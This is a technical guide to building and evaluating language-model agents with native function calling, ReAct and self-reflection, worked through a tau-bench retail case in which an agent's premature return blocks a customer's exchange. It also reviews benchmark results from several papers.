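# Function calling, ReAct and self-reflection for language-model agents in changing environments: how to build, test and choose between them

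## What the three scaffolds are and what makes an environment dynamic

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses one action after another until it has finished a task. Businesses use agents to write software, look things up and deal with customers. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as a database lookup or a refund. If a programmer has fixed the sequence of model calls beforehand, engineers call the program a workflow instead.

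The model can do none of this on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), a textbook, describes a language model as a function from tokens to tokens, tokens being the word fragments that models read and write. Such a function keeps no memory from one call to the next and cannot reach a shop's database. If the model produces the words "refund order 12", money moves only if another program reads the words, recognises an instruction and carries it out. That program, together with the prompts that tell the model how to phrase its instructions, is the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness.

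The scaffold runs a loop. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper about robots, gives the whole control flow in a few lines, and coding agents use the same loop. Each turn, the scaffold gathers the context, which consists of the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the record of everything so far. The model reads the context and outputs a tool call. The scaffold runs the tool and appends the result to the record, and the next turn begins. A response without a tool call ends the task, except in a customer-service agent, where the response goes to the customer and the model reads the customer's answer next.

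### Three designs

**Native function calling** uses a model that its provider has trained to emit tool calls in a fixed structured format, which the provider's software parses. In OpenAI's *function calling* guide, a developer sends the model a request and a list of tools, each with a JSON schema (a machine-readable description of the fields a call must fill in). The model returns a call, and the developer's application, not the model, runs the code. The application then sends the output back with the earlier messages, and the model writes its reply.

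**ReAct**, short for reasoning and acting, is a loop in which the model writes a thought, then an action, then reads an observation. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) defines it by expanding the agent's choices from A, the set of ordinary actions, to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of language. A thought is a choice from L. It changes nothing outside the agent and returns no observation, but it is added to the context from which the model chooses its next step. In the original experiments the model was Google's PaLM-540B, and thoughts, actions and observations were all plain text, in a format the model imitated from one to six worked examples in its prompt. For questions answered using Wikipedia, thoughts and actions strictly alternated. For long household tasks in a text game, the model chose when to write a thought, so even the first version of ReAct did not require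 one before every action.

**Self-reflection** means any added step in which a model criticises an agent's plan, action, answer or past attempt. The term covers two very different methods. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes one that can be called retry reflection. An "actor" attempts the task, an "evaluator" scores the attempt, and after a failure another model call writes a short lesson about what went wrong. The actor then starts the task afresh with the lesson in its memory, which usually holds one to three lessons. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term for a pre-execution check. The scaffold pauses the agent after it proposes a tool call. One model call picks out the rules relevant to the customer's requests, and another compares the proposed call with those rules and writes a justification.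 The check runs once per proposed tool call, because each pass keeps the customer waiting.

### Why the three are not rivals

Function calling, ReAct and self-reflection are separate design choices that a builder can combine, though papers often list them side by side in one results table as if they were alternatives. Native function calling is a format for actions, used instead of plain text that the scaffold has to parse. ReAct has the model write out its reasoning before it acts. Self-reflection adds an optional feedback step. For example, a single agent can write a thought, emit a native function call, and have a second model check that call before it runs.

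Builders combine these scaffolds. Shinn and colleagues used ReAct as the actor inside Reflexion. Roitman describes a ReAct agent whose thoughts go to a log while the harness extracts structured tool calls from the model's output. *SkVM* (2026) uses "ReAct loop" to mean the ordinary cycle in which any present-day agent reasons, issues a tool call and reads the result. Comparing ReAct with function calling makes little sense under that definition.

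Papers also use the names in other ways. The agents in *IdeaTaste* (2026) follow ReAct, but every response must contain exactly one tagged action from a short list, and one of those actions is writing down a plan. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classifies ReAct as self-reflection, alongside Reflexion. ReAct doesn't require the model to criticise anything and has no separate step for criticism, although a ReAct thought may well contain some ("that search found nothing useful, try another name"), which partly justifies the classification.

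So the phrase "ReAct versus function calling" can stand for several experiments, or for a mixture of them:

| What the experiment compares | Action format | Written thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Text ReAct and native calls without thoughts | differs | differ |
| Text ReAct and text actions without thoughts | same | differ |
| Native calls with thoughts and native calls without | same | differ |
| Text ReAct and native calls with thoughts | differs | same |

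*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, makes the comparisons in the first two rows. It also tests function-calling agents with an extra "think" function, which comes close to the comparison in the third. People usually have the first comparison in mind, and it is the hardest to interpret. If text ReAct loses there, that result alone doesn't show whether the thoughts or the plain-text format caused the loss.

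### What makes an environment dynamic

An environment is whatever the agent's tools and messages act upon. It is dynamic if its state changes during the task. The environment for the Wikipedia questions in the original ReAct experiments was nearly static, because searches returned sentences without changing Wikipedia, and a bad search only wasted a step. A shop's order system is dynamic.

The most direct source of change is the agent itself. A write action is a tool call that alters the environment, often irreversibly. The retail half of τ-bench has seven write tools, which let the agent cancel a pending order; change its address, payment method or items; return or exchange items from a delivered order; and edit a customer's default address. Each successful call changes the database that later calls use.

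A user who reveals facts bit by bit also makes an environment dynamic. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees. Mishra and colleagues describe this as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step on incomplete information. The hidden state consists of a snapshot of the database and the customer's private context, which covers who they are, what they want and how much of it they have revealed so far. Database tools respond deterministically, but the customer's replies are random and may reveal a little more of the script. Two runs of the same task can therefore diverge even if the agent's first message is the same.

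Tools can also fail or change. A service times out, or its owner renames a parameter, and a call that worked yesterday returns an error. τ-bench keeps its tools fixed, so an agent that does well on it may still be unable to recover when a tool breaks.

### A return that nobody can take back

Retail task 19 of τ-bench shows the first two kinds of change. Its fictional customer, Mei Davis, has received an order of four items: a water bottle at $54.04, a pet bed at $195.11, an office chair at $499.28 and a skateboard at $182.03. In the script given to the simulator, she asks to return the bottle and exchange the bed and the chair for their cheapest versions, making both requests together. If the shop can do only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both figures. She is also in debt and sad, and she speaks very briefly.

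The shop can do only one. Its domain policy, the written rules that the agent must follow, allows a return or an exchange only while an order's status is "delivered". A return changes the status to "return requested" and an exchange changes it to "exchange requested", so whichever comes first prevents the other. The agent should tell her this, give her the two sums, $54.04 for the return and $41.64 for the exchanges, and then process the return.

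Mishra and colleagues print a run in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played both the agent and the customer. Mei opens with both requests, though the simulator makes a small error and has her ask for "cheaper" versions where her script has "cheapest". The agent verifies her identity, looks up the order, sees that it has been delivered, and tells her that she can return the bottle and exchange the other two items. She asks how much the exchanges would save. The agent looks up the products and reports $14.18 on the bed and $27.46 on the chair. She tells it to go ahead with everything. The agent's call to the return tool succeeds, but its call to the exchange tool then fails with an error that a non-delivered order cannot be exchanged. The agent reports the error, guesses that the cause is "a status issue", and offers to transfer her to a human. She declines, and the conversation ends.

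By the time the error appeared, the agent had no tool that could fix the order, even if it had worked out exactly what had happened. Returns and exchanges require a "delivered" order, cancellations and modifications require a "pending" one, and no sequence of calls could return this order to either status. The only other write tool changes a customer's default address, so the agent's only remaining option was to transfer the customer to a human. The agent had all the information it needed before its first write, because its standing instructions contained the policy and the exchange tool's description included the limit of one return or exchange per order.

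Yao and colleagues score a τ-bench conversation on whether the final database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent's messages contain the required information. The final database in this run is correct, with the bottle returned and nothing else changed, because the exchange tool rejected the order before changing anything. But the agent's messages lack the two required sums. The agent gave the savings on the bed and the chair separately, which add up to $41.64, but never stated that total or the $54.04. Mei got the better of her two options by luck. If the agent had called the exchange tool first, the shop would have refused the return, and she would have saved $12.40 less without being asked which option she preferred.

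How much each scaffold could help also depends on timing. Native function calling offers no protection, since both calls were well formed. A ReAct thought could help if the model wrote it before the return and it happened to contain the rule. A pre-execution check comes at the right time, but the return on its own breaks no rule, because the order was delivered and the customer had agreed. The checker would have to consider the call together with the exchange she had also asked for. Retry reflection comes too late. Shinn and colleagues reset the household game before every new attempt, but a shop cannot reset Mei's order. Yao and colleagues left retry reflection out of their τ-bench experiments because a real agent gets one chance to serve the customer.

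### Accuracy, consistency and controllability

Comparisons of these designs often use three terms. Accuracy is the average share of runs that succeed, which the τ-bench literature writes as pass^1. Consistency is how often repeated runs of the same task end the same way. It is usually measured by pass^k, the chance that all k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Controllability is how well a builder can hold the agent to stated rules and change its behaviour through instructions.

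Controllability is harder to define. Mishra and colleagues conclude that function calling offers "limited controllability", but they measure success rates and the number of turns in a conversation, so their conclusion rests on how they interpret failures like Mei's. In the ReAct paper, Yao and colleagues call their method controllable in a narrower sense, meaning that a person watching the run can edit one of the agent's thoughts to change what it does next. This isn't possible when an agent makes native calls without writing out its thoughts.

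## Building an agent with native function calling

The correct outcome of Mei Davis's conversation takes one write action, the return of her water bottle. In τ-bench the tool for it is a Python function that takes an order ID, a list of item IDs and a payment method ID. The function runs on the shop's side, and the model works from a written definition of it. For the API of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a developer could write the definition like this:

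```json
{
  "name": "return_delivered_order_items",
  "description": "Returns items from a delivered order and sets the order's status to 'return requested'. Use it only after the customer has confirmed the items and the refund method. An order allows one return or one exchange in total, so this call rules out any later exchange of the same order. It does not work on pending orders.",
  "strict": true,
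  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string", "description": "Order number with '#'"},
      "item_ids": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"},
                   "description": "Item IDs (not product IDs) to return"},
      "payment_method_id": {"type": "string",
                            "description": "Where the refund goes"}
    },
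    "required": ["order_id", "item_ids", "payment_method_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

According to Anthropic's current guide, *Define tools*, a tool definition needs a name, a plain-text description and a schema that gives the type of each argument.

### One turn, step by step

The application sends the definition in its request, along with the shop's policy and the conversation so far. A model reads a single string of tokens, so a program has to convert the request into that string. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, this program is the chat template, a script that comes with the model and sets where each message and tool definition goes. Anthropic's API does the equivalent on its own servers. It writes a system prompt that tells the model it has tools, explains the format for calls, lists the definitions in JSON Schema and then adds the developer's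 instructions. So native function calling also puts the tools into the prompt. It is native because the provider picks the wording and has trained the model on it.

The model then generates its reply. If the reply contains a call, a parser on the server extracts the call and hands the application a structured object. For Mei, the right one is:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "return_delivered_order_items",
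  "input": {
    "order_id": "#W2890441",
    "item_ids": ["2366567022"],
    "payment_method_id": "credit_card_1061405"
  }
}
```

The application looks up the function with that name, runs it with those arguments and collects the output. It then makes a second request, which Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* shows in code. This request repeats everything in the first, adds the model's message unchanged, and ends with a new message containing the result and the ID of the call it answers. The application returns errors the same way, as text, and the model received the refusal of Mei's exchange in such a message.

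Resending the same input with each model call costs money. Yao and colleagues paid about $0.38 per retail task for their GPT-4o agent, and 95.9% of that was for input, mostly the policy and function definitions. Providers reduce this cost by caching, which reuses the work already done on the unchanged beginning of a prompt. In its guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI therefore advises developers to put the fixed parts of a prompt first and the changing parts last.

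### Strict schemas, forced calls and parallel calls

Nothing in the loop so far guarantees that a call fits its schema. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes two typical errors that can break the function. The model writes the string "2" where the function expects the number 2, or it leaves out a required field. Setting `strict` to true, as in the definition above, prevents both. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* calls the technique grammar-constrained sampling. A model writes one token at a time, choosing each by probability, and the constrained sampler rules out every token that would violate the schema. After the field name `item_ids`, for example, the model can only write a list of strings.

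There is little reason to leave strict mode off for a write action, but it checks only the call's format. The order record lists Mei's bottle with an item ID, 2366567022, and a product ID, 8310926033. Both are ten-digit strings, so a call that uses the wrong one still passes the schema. The shop's code can catch that mistake by comparing every item ID with the order, as τ-bench's exchange function does before it changes anything. But that check can't catch a call that returns the $499.28 office chair instead of the $54.04 bottle, because the chair is also in the order.

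The developer also controls whether the model can or must call tools. In Anthropic's API the default setting, `auto`, lets the model decide. `any` makes it call some tool, `tool` makes it call a particular one, and `none` forbids calls. Forcing a call suits a step where the developer already knows what has to happen, such as filing every incoming message under a category. The server forces a call by writing the start of the reply itself, so the model cannot explain or reason before it fills in the arguments. Anthropic states that the missing explanation should not reduce performance. Forcing still seems unwise for an irreversible write, since reasoning before the call might have saved Mei's exchange.

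Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, no longer accept forced tool calls and return an error. Anthropic tells developers to use `auto` with strict schemas instead and to name the tool in the prompt. Older recipes that start a conversation with a forced lookup will break on these models.

A model can also put several calls in one message, which saves round trips and helps with requests that cover several things. The application must then run every call and return a result for each, as the sample loop in Anthropic's cookbook does. In *The Art of Tool Interface Design*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), for example, a customer asks for the most expensive version of everything in an order, and the agent searches for four replacement products in a single round.

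Parallel searches are safe because they change nothing. If an agent sends Mei's return and her exchange together, it commits to both before reading the result of either, and the shop carries out whichever arrives first. It is sensible for the application to allow parallel reads but refuse a second write to the same order until the model has read the result of the first.

### Writing the tools

Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance". It recommends at least three or four sentences on what the tool does, when to use it, what each argument means and what the tool will not do. For this reason, the return tool's description above includes the one-return-or-exchange limit. The model has the definition in its context whenever it considers the call, whereas in a long policy document the same rule would be one of dozens. But a description cannot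 enforce a rule. In the failed conversation, GPT-4o called the return tool first even though the exchange tool's description contained the limit.

Anthropic recommends merging related operations into fewer tools with an `action` argument, because similar tools are easy to confuse. It also recommends returning only the fields that the model needs for its next step. Example inputs help with complicated arguments and use between 20 and 200 tokens each.

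Wu and colleagues went further by moving some of the difficulty from the model into the tools. In their version of the τ-bench shop, the first call to any write tool is a dry run. The code checks the arguments, reports any errors, and returns a message asking the customer to confirm. The database changes only after a confirmed second step. They also replaced the product lookup, which returned every variant of a product and left the model to find the right one. The new tool takes a request in plain language ("most expensive, size 9"), uses a second model call to translate it into a filter, and applies the filter with ordinary code.

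With these tools, GPT-4o's success rate on the retail tasks rose from 68.3% to 82.6%, and that of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, rose from 49.6% to 81.9%. Each figure is an average over five runs, and the researchers corrected faulty task scripts for the baselines too. The gains are large for a change that involved no training, but they can't be credited to the tools alone. The new agent also made several calls per round and worked from a trimmed context, which neither baseline did. It also wrote a thought before each action, which the Llama baseline, a ReAct agent, did but the GPT-4o baseline did not. Wu and colleagues did not measure the effect of each change separately.

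### Where the reasoning goes

At each turn, the function-calling agents that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024 produced either a message to the customer or a tool call, with no separate reasoning step. Writing thoughts helped the text agents in the same experiments, so Yao and colleagues added a "think" function to the function-calling agents, but this did not improve their results. The researchers guessed that the models had not been trained to reason this way.

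Willison's *The "think" tool* reprints the tool's definition. The tool takes a single text argument, `thought`, and its description states that it will not fetch information or change the database. Willison writes that the tool "does nothing at all". Calling it adds the model's own words to the record, which the model reads on its next step. This makes it a ReAct thought in the format of a function call.

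In March 2025 Anthropic reported that the tool did work with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it tested this on τ-bench, where the tool is part of the standard environment:

| τ-bench half | Without the tool | With the tool | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.783 | 0.812 | nothing |
| Airline | 0.370 | 0.570 | a prompt with worked examples of how to reason about requests |

The figures are pass^1. According to Anthropic, the gains lasted up to pass^5, so the tool also made repeated runs more consistent.

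The airline result is better known than the retail result but harder to interpret. Anthropic tested the plain model, the tool alone, extended thinking alone (a mode in which the model reasons before it starts its reply) and the tool with the special prompt. The tool alone did better than the plain model, about as well as extended thinking, and clearly worse than the tool with the prompt. Nobody tested the prompt without the tool. Much of the 20-point gain may therefore come from showing the model how to reason about airline rules, regardless of where it wrote the reasoning. In retail, where the tool was the only change, the gain was 2.9 points, or about three of the 115 tasks. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Anthropic measured an average gain of 1.6%, from 30 runs with the tool and 144 without.

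Anthropic found no benefit from the think tool when a task needs one call or a few parallel ones, or has few rules to follow. The tool helped in long chains of calls, when the model had to think about a result before continuing. Extended thinking didn't cover this case in early 2025 because it took place before the reply, while the think tool worked during it. In December 2025, Anthropic added a notice to its report that extended thinking had improved and most developers should now use it instead of a think tool.

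### Reasoning between calls

The advice changed because current models can reason in the middle of a task without a special tool. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes how Claude returns its reasoning in separate thinking blocks, which on current models can also appear between tool calls, a feature called interleaved thinking. In its example, a user asks how the revenue from 150 units at $50 compares with the monthly average. Without interleaving, the model reasons once, calls a calculator, then queries a database and answers without reasoning again. With interleaving, it can reason after each result. In Mei's conversation, a model could reason after the order lookup and work out that the return would rule out the exchange.

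The model may also skip reasoning before it acts. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains that older models with a fixed thinking budget reasoned on every request, while newer ones determine whether to reason on each request and, at low effort settings, may not do so on easy inputs. A return that looks routine is an easy input. A builder who wants reasoning before every write should raise the effort setting and check the logs to confirm that thinking blocks precede the writes.

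The application has to carry this reasoning from one request to the next. Anthropic's API returns blocks that contain the full reasoning in encrypted form, with at most a readable summary. Developers must send these blocks back complete and unaltered with the tool result. If an application drops them, it may get no error, and the model continues without the reasoning that led to its call. This can easily happen when an application keeps only blocks labelled "thinking", because it loses the ones that Anthropic's safety systems have relabelled as redacted. OpenAI likewise tells developers who move tool-heavy applications to GPT-5.5 to verify that they replay the model's earlier output correctly.

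With newer Claude models, the API also checks what came before a thinking block, and can reject the request if the application has since changed the system prompt, the tool list or an earlier message. This can be a problem for the agent built by Wu and colleagues, which changes the tool list mid-conversation by hiding every tool except the authentication tools until the customer has proved their identity. According to Anthropic, the application can drop the affected blocks and the request will go through, but the model loses that reasoning. It is simpler to keep the tool list fixed and have the other tools return an error until the customer has been authenticated.

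The encryption also prevents anyone from editing a thought in the middle of a run, which the original ReAct agents allowed. Anthropic warns that a tool argument asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and it recommends asking for a short explanation of the call instead. The think tool's only argument is a request for a thought, so using the 2025 recipe with a current Claude model may trigger this refusal.

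### Failures that come with the format

Even with strict schemas and better reasoning, agents still fail in several ways, most often by making a well-formed call with the wrong content. Yao and colleagues examined 36 retail conversations that a GPT-4o agent had failed through its own fault. In 55% of them, the agent had filled in a wrong argument or given the customer wrong or incomplete information. In one, a customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter, and the agent picked the wrong lamp from a long list of variants. Weaker models also invented IDs more often. GPT-3.5 made 2.08 calls per task with a nonexistent ID, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o. Code catches invented IDs easily because the lookup fails, but the exchange for the wrong lamp goes through because that lamp is a real product. Moving the search into code, as Wu and colleagues did, is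 a better defence against this error than any check on the final call.

Another 25% of the failures were wrong decisions, including calls made too early. One customer wanted to exchange a couple of items. The policy told the agent to collect all of them into one list, since the exchange tool works only once per order. The agent exchanged one item straight away, so the other could no longer be exchanged. The customer had approved the call without knowing it would be the only one. A confirmation step helps here only if the message also tells the customer what the action rules out. The dry run of Wu and colleagues can include that warning because ordinary code generates it.

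Agents also call tools unnecessarily. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which some tasks need a tool and others, such as naming the capital of France, do not. On 750 easy tasks, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls. Telling models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly reduced the number of calls, including necessary ones. With this instruction, average accuracy across six open-weight models fell by 11.1 points on hard tasks and 6.3 points on easy tasks.

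The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to predict whether a task needed a tool. They used its prediction to start each reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question". Calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 points. The method needs access to a model's internals, so it works for open-weight models that a company runs itself. Anthropic's current API would also reject the pre-written opening. In a shop, though, a needless lookup costs a fraction of a cent and adds a short delay. A needless write is far worse, and an instruction to use tools sparingly would be an imprecise way to prevent it.

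Sun and colleagues also found that instructing models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting reduced accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. Both models described the call they were about to make and then never made a valid one. Telling a model to think first can therefore stop it from making valid function calls if its training didn't combine reasoning with function calling.

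Some tool calls never reach the parser in usable form, and others fail because of the parser. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, ran 16 models, most of them on their own servers, and had to pick a parser to match each model's format. The parser designated for Google's Gemma 3 models could not read their output. Velvet, an Italian model, had reportedly been trained to call tools, but the researchers could not find out which format it used, and the parsers they tried did not work. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored zero on every task that required parallel calls because of a known flaw in its response format. Hosted models can have problems too. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as plain text when thinking is switched off.

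In a customer-service agent, such a failure is easy to misread. The scaffold treats any reply without a tool call as a message to the customer, so the customer receives a line of code and the shop's database doesn't change. In the logs, the model appears not to have acted, although it tried to. Anyone testing an open-weight model should read some raw output before blaming the model for a low score.

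### Native calls against tools written into the prompt

A developer can bypass the provider's function-calling format by describing the tools in the prompt and extracting calls from the model's text output. Sassella and colleagues compared this "prompt mode" with native function calling on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. The version they used had 4,423 items. Some require one or more calls in a single reply, some run over several turns, and some offer only irrelevant tools, so the model should call none.

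Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B were consistently more accurate in prompt mode, with overall scores of 54.2% and 45.3%, although Meta had trained both to emit structured calls. The researchers published only the better mode's scores for these models, so the size of the advantage is unknown. They don't explain it, but one possible cause is a format that these models handle badly, which would fit what Sun and colleagues saw in other Llama models.

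For GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, they published both sets of scores:

| Group of tasks | Native | Prompt mode |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply, written by experts | 65.4% | 76.7% |
| Single reply, contributed by users | 66.8% | 63.6% |
| Several turns | 37.0% | 0.8% |
| Irrelevant tools | 88.5% | 45.4% |
| Overall | 64.4% | 46.6% |

In Sassella and colleagues' results, prompt mode was clearly better on the expert-written single-reply tasks. They write that it was also clearly better on the user-contributed ones, but native mode was ahead there by 3.2 points, which is less than two standard errors and could be chance.

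Part of prompt mode's lead on the expert-written tasks comes from the benchmark's scoring. In native mode, GPT-5 nano often answered simple mathematical questions correctly without calling the tool, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Sun and colleagues would have counted it as good judgement. Native calling leads by 36 points on multi-turn tasks, which most resemble customer-service conversations. Native calls are the better choice for a hosted model of this kind. For a small open-weight model, it is worth testing both modes on a few dozen real tasks first, because the model may not perform best with the format its makers trained it on.

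## Building a ReAct agent

The original ReAct agents needed no tool-calling API, only a model that continues the text it receives. *ReAct Prompting* (Yao, 2023) provides code for running them with OpenAI's GPT-3. The loop that answers questions from Wikipedia takes about thirty lines of Python.

### The text loop

The prompt tells the model to solve a question in "interleaving Thought, Action, Observation steps" and lists three actions. `Search[entity]` returns the opening of a Wikipedia page, `Lookup[keyword]` returns the next sentence on that page containing the keyword, and `Finish[answer]` ends the task. Six worked examples follow, and then the question. From there the program repeats four steps:

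1. It adds "Thought 1:" to the end of the prompt and asks the model to continue.
2. The API stops the model as soon as it writes "Observation 1:" on a new line.
3. A parser splits the output at "Action 1:" into a thought and an action.
4. The program runs the action and adds the thought, the action and the real result to the prompt. Then it starts again with "Thought 2:".

After seven rounds without a `Finish`, the program submits an empty answer.

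The string in step 2 is a stop sequence, and the loop depends on it. In the worked examples, an observation follows every search or lookup, so the model will most likely write one after its own searches and lookups. Without the stop sequence, it would make up a Wikipedia paragraph and reason from it.

The household game uses a simpler version. Each line the model writes is either a thought or an action, and the stop sequence is a newline. If the line starts with "think:", the program returns "OK." and the model continues.

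As with native calls, the program sends the whole growing transcript at every step. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) reran the household game in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. Their 134 games took about 14 million input tokens, or roughly 100,000 per game, and only 150,000 output tokens.

### Mei's order as text

In the τ-bench experiments, Yao and colleagues gave their text agents no worked examples, only an instruction to write "Thought:" with some reasoning and "Action:" with a call in JSON. Mei Davis's conversation turns on the step after the agent has looked up her order and the product prices, and before it changes anything. A good agent could write this:

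```
Thought: The order is delivered, and the shop allows one return or one
exchange per order, not both. Returning the bottle refunds $54.04. Exchanging
the bed and the chair saves $14.18 + $27.46 = $41.64. She has to choose
before I change anything.
Action: {"name": "respond", "arguments": {"content": "I can return the bottle
or exchange the bed and chair, but not both. The return refunds $54.04 and
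the exchanges save $41.64. Which do you prefer?"}}
```

The scaffold sends the message, and Mei's reply becomes the next observation. The stop sequence matters more here than it did with Wikipedia, because a model that kept writing could invent Mei's reply and then return the bottle without her consent.

Some settings from the original code would also cause trouble in a shop. Yao capped each output at 100 tokens, and the step above is longer than that, so its JSON would be cut off and the parser couldn't read the action. The code also retries a Wikipedia request up to ten times if it times out. Repeating a search is harmless, but a refund that timed out may still have gone through, so the scaffold should look up the order again before it retries a write action.

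### The original experiments

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct in 2022 on four tasks. In HotpotQA, the agent answers questions that need facts from at least two Wikipedia pages. In FEVER, it decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. ALFWorld is the household game, in which the agent might have to find a spray bottle and put it on the toilet. The house can have 50 or more places to look. WebShop is a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million products, where the agent has to buy one that fits a customer's request.

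The main comparison was with an agent whose worked examples were the same except that the researchers had deleted the thoughts. On the Wikipedia tasks they also tried thoughts without any searching. These are the success rates with PaLM-540B, in percent:

| Task | Actions only | Thoughts only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 25.7 | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| FEVER | 58.9 | 56.3 | 60.9 |
| ALFWorld (best of six prompts) | 45 | not tested | 71 |
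| WebShop | 30.1 | not tested | 40.0 |

On the Wikipedia tasks, adding thoughts raised scores by at most two points, and on HotpotQA the model did better when it reasoned from memory alone. The gains were large in the two tasks where an agent has to keep track of a long series of actions. Both ALFWorld scores are inflated because each comes from the best of six prompts, but ReAct's worst prompt still scored 48%, higher than the best prompt without thoughts.

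The researchers also read 200 HotpotQA runs, 50 correct and 50 incorrect from each of ReAct and the thoughts-only method. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the thoughts-only failures and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, including runs where the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. In another 23%, a search returned nothing useful and the model had trouble recovering.

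Smaller models struggled to learn ReAct from examples in the prompt. With the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods on HotpotQA. After the researchers trained those models on 3,000 successful runs, it was the best of the four. This fits later results with the "think" function, which did not help the function-calling models of 2024 but helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later.

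### Why the thoughts helped

According to Yao and colleagues, thoughts let the model write out reasoning that it would otherwise have to do silently while choosing an action. The model uses them to split the goal into parts, note which parts are finished, and bring in common knowledge, such as where people keep spray bottles. Without thoughts, one ALFWorld agent kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one. When the researchers restricted the thoughts to the current goal and subgoal, the best ALFWorld score fell from 71% to 53%, so the content of the thoughts seemed to matter.

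Verma and colleagues doubted this. They reran ALFWorld with newer models and changed one thing at a time in the two worked examples. In one version they replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase like "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step". The table gives success rates in percent, over 134 games for the GPT-3.5 models and 60 for the other two:

| Worked examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
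|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct examples | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts replaced with a stock phrase | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Objects renamed with synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that neither the content of the thoughts nor their place between the actions explains ReAct's performance, and that the model mostly imitates examples that closely resemble its task. The last row is strong evidence for imitation. All six types of ALFWorld task share the same rules and most of the same actions, yet no model got above 7% when both examples came from a different type. When GPT-3.5 Instruct was given examples of putting one object somewhere and had to put two objects there, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%.

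The evidence on thoughts is weaker than their conclusion. Claude 3 Opus, the best model in the test, won 34 of 60 games with real thoughts in its examples and 18 with the stock phrase, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. None of the experiments removed thoughts entirely, so they don't contradict the original finding that ReAct beats acting alone. GPT-4 won only 23.3% of its games with the original examples, while the much older GPT-3 had won 78.4% with Yao's code. Something about this text format suited the newer models badly, so their scores are a poor guide to how much thoughts can help.

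The gain from moving the thoughts to the start doesn't carry over to a shop either. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) added WebShop and more models in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, the peer-reviewed version of the work, and reached the same conclusions. But they note that they could move the thoughts only because ALFWorld doesn't change dynamically. In a shop, an agent can't reason about Mei's two savings until it has looked up the prices.

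A ReAct prompt that uses worked examples should include one for each type of request. With six examples, one per type of task, scores stayed close to the original for the three models whose context could hold them. A request like Mei's, which mixes a return with an exchange, may still not match any example. Including failed actions in the examples can also help. When Verma and colleagues added two failed actions to each example, each with the game's reply "Nothing happens", GPT-4's score rose from 23.3% to 50% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 27.6% to 43.3%, while the other two models' scores barely changed.

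### ReAct with native calls

Most of ReAct's text-based scaffolding is unnecessary if the model can call tools natively. The model still writes a thought, either as ordinary text before the call or as hidden reasoning, but the action is a native call. Its turn ends with that call, so the scaffold needs no stop sequence, and worked examples of the format are optional.

In customer service, an agent that writes its thoughts as ordinary text can end up showing them to the customer. When a message contains both text and a tool call, the application can log the text as a thought and run the call. But the decisive step in Mei's case ends in a reply to her instead of a tool call, so nothing separates the thought from the reply. The old text format separated them with labels. With native calls, a builder can put the thought in the model's hidden reasoning or make replying to the customer a tool.

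Both forms are called ReAct. *The Art of Prompt Design*, a tutorial by Sam1320 and slundberg for the Python library Guidance, builds the pattern once with the library's general tools interface and once with a function made for ReAct.

A study's prompts are the first place to check which form of ReAct it used. If they require "Thought:" and "Action:" labels, and the code sets a stop sequence or searches the output for an action, the study used text ReAct. If the request to the model contains a list of tool definitions, the actions are native calls. Then it matters whether the model reasoned at all, which depends on the prompt and on whether the researchers switched on a thinking mode. An error category for unparseable output usually points to text ReAct.

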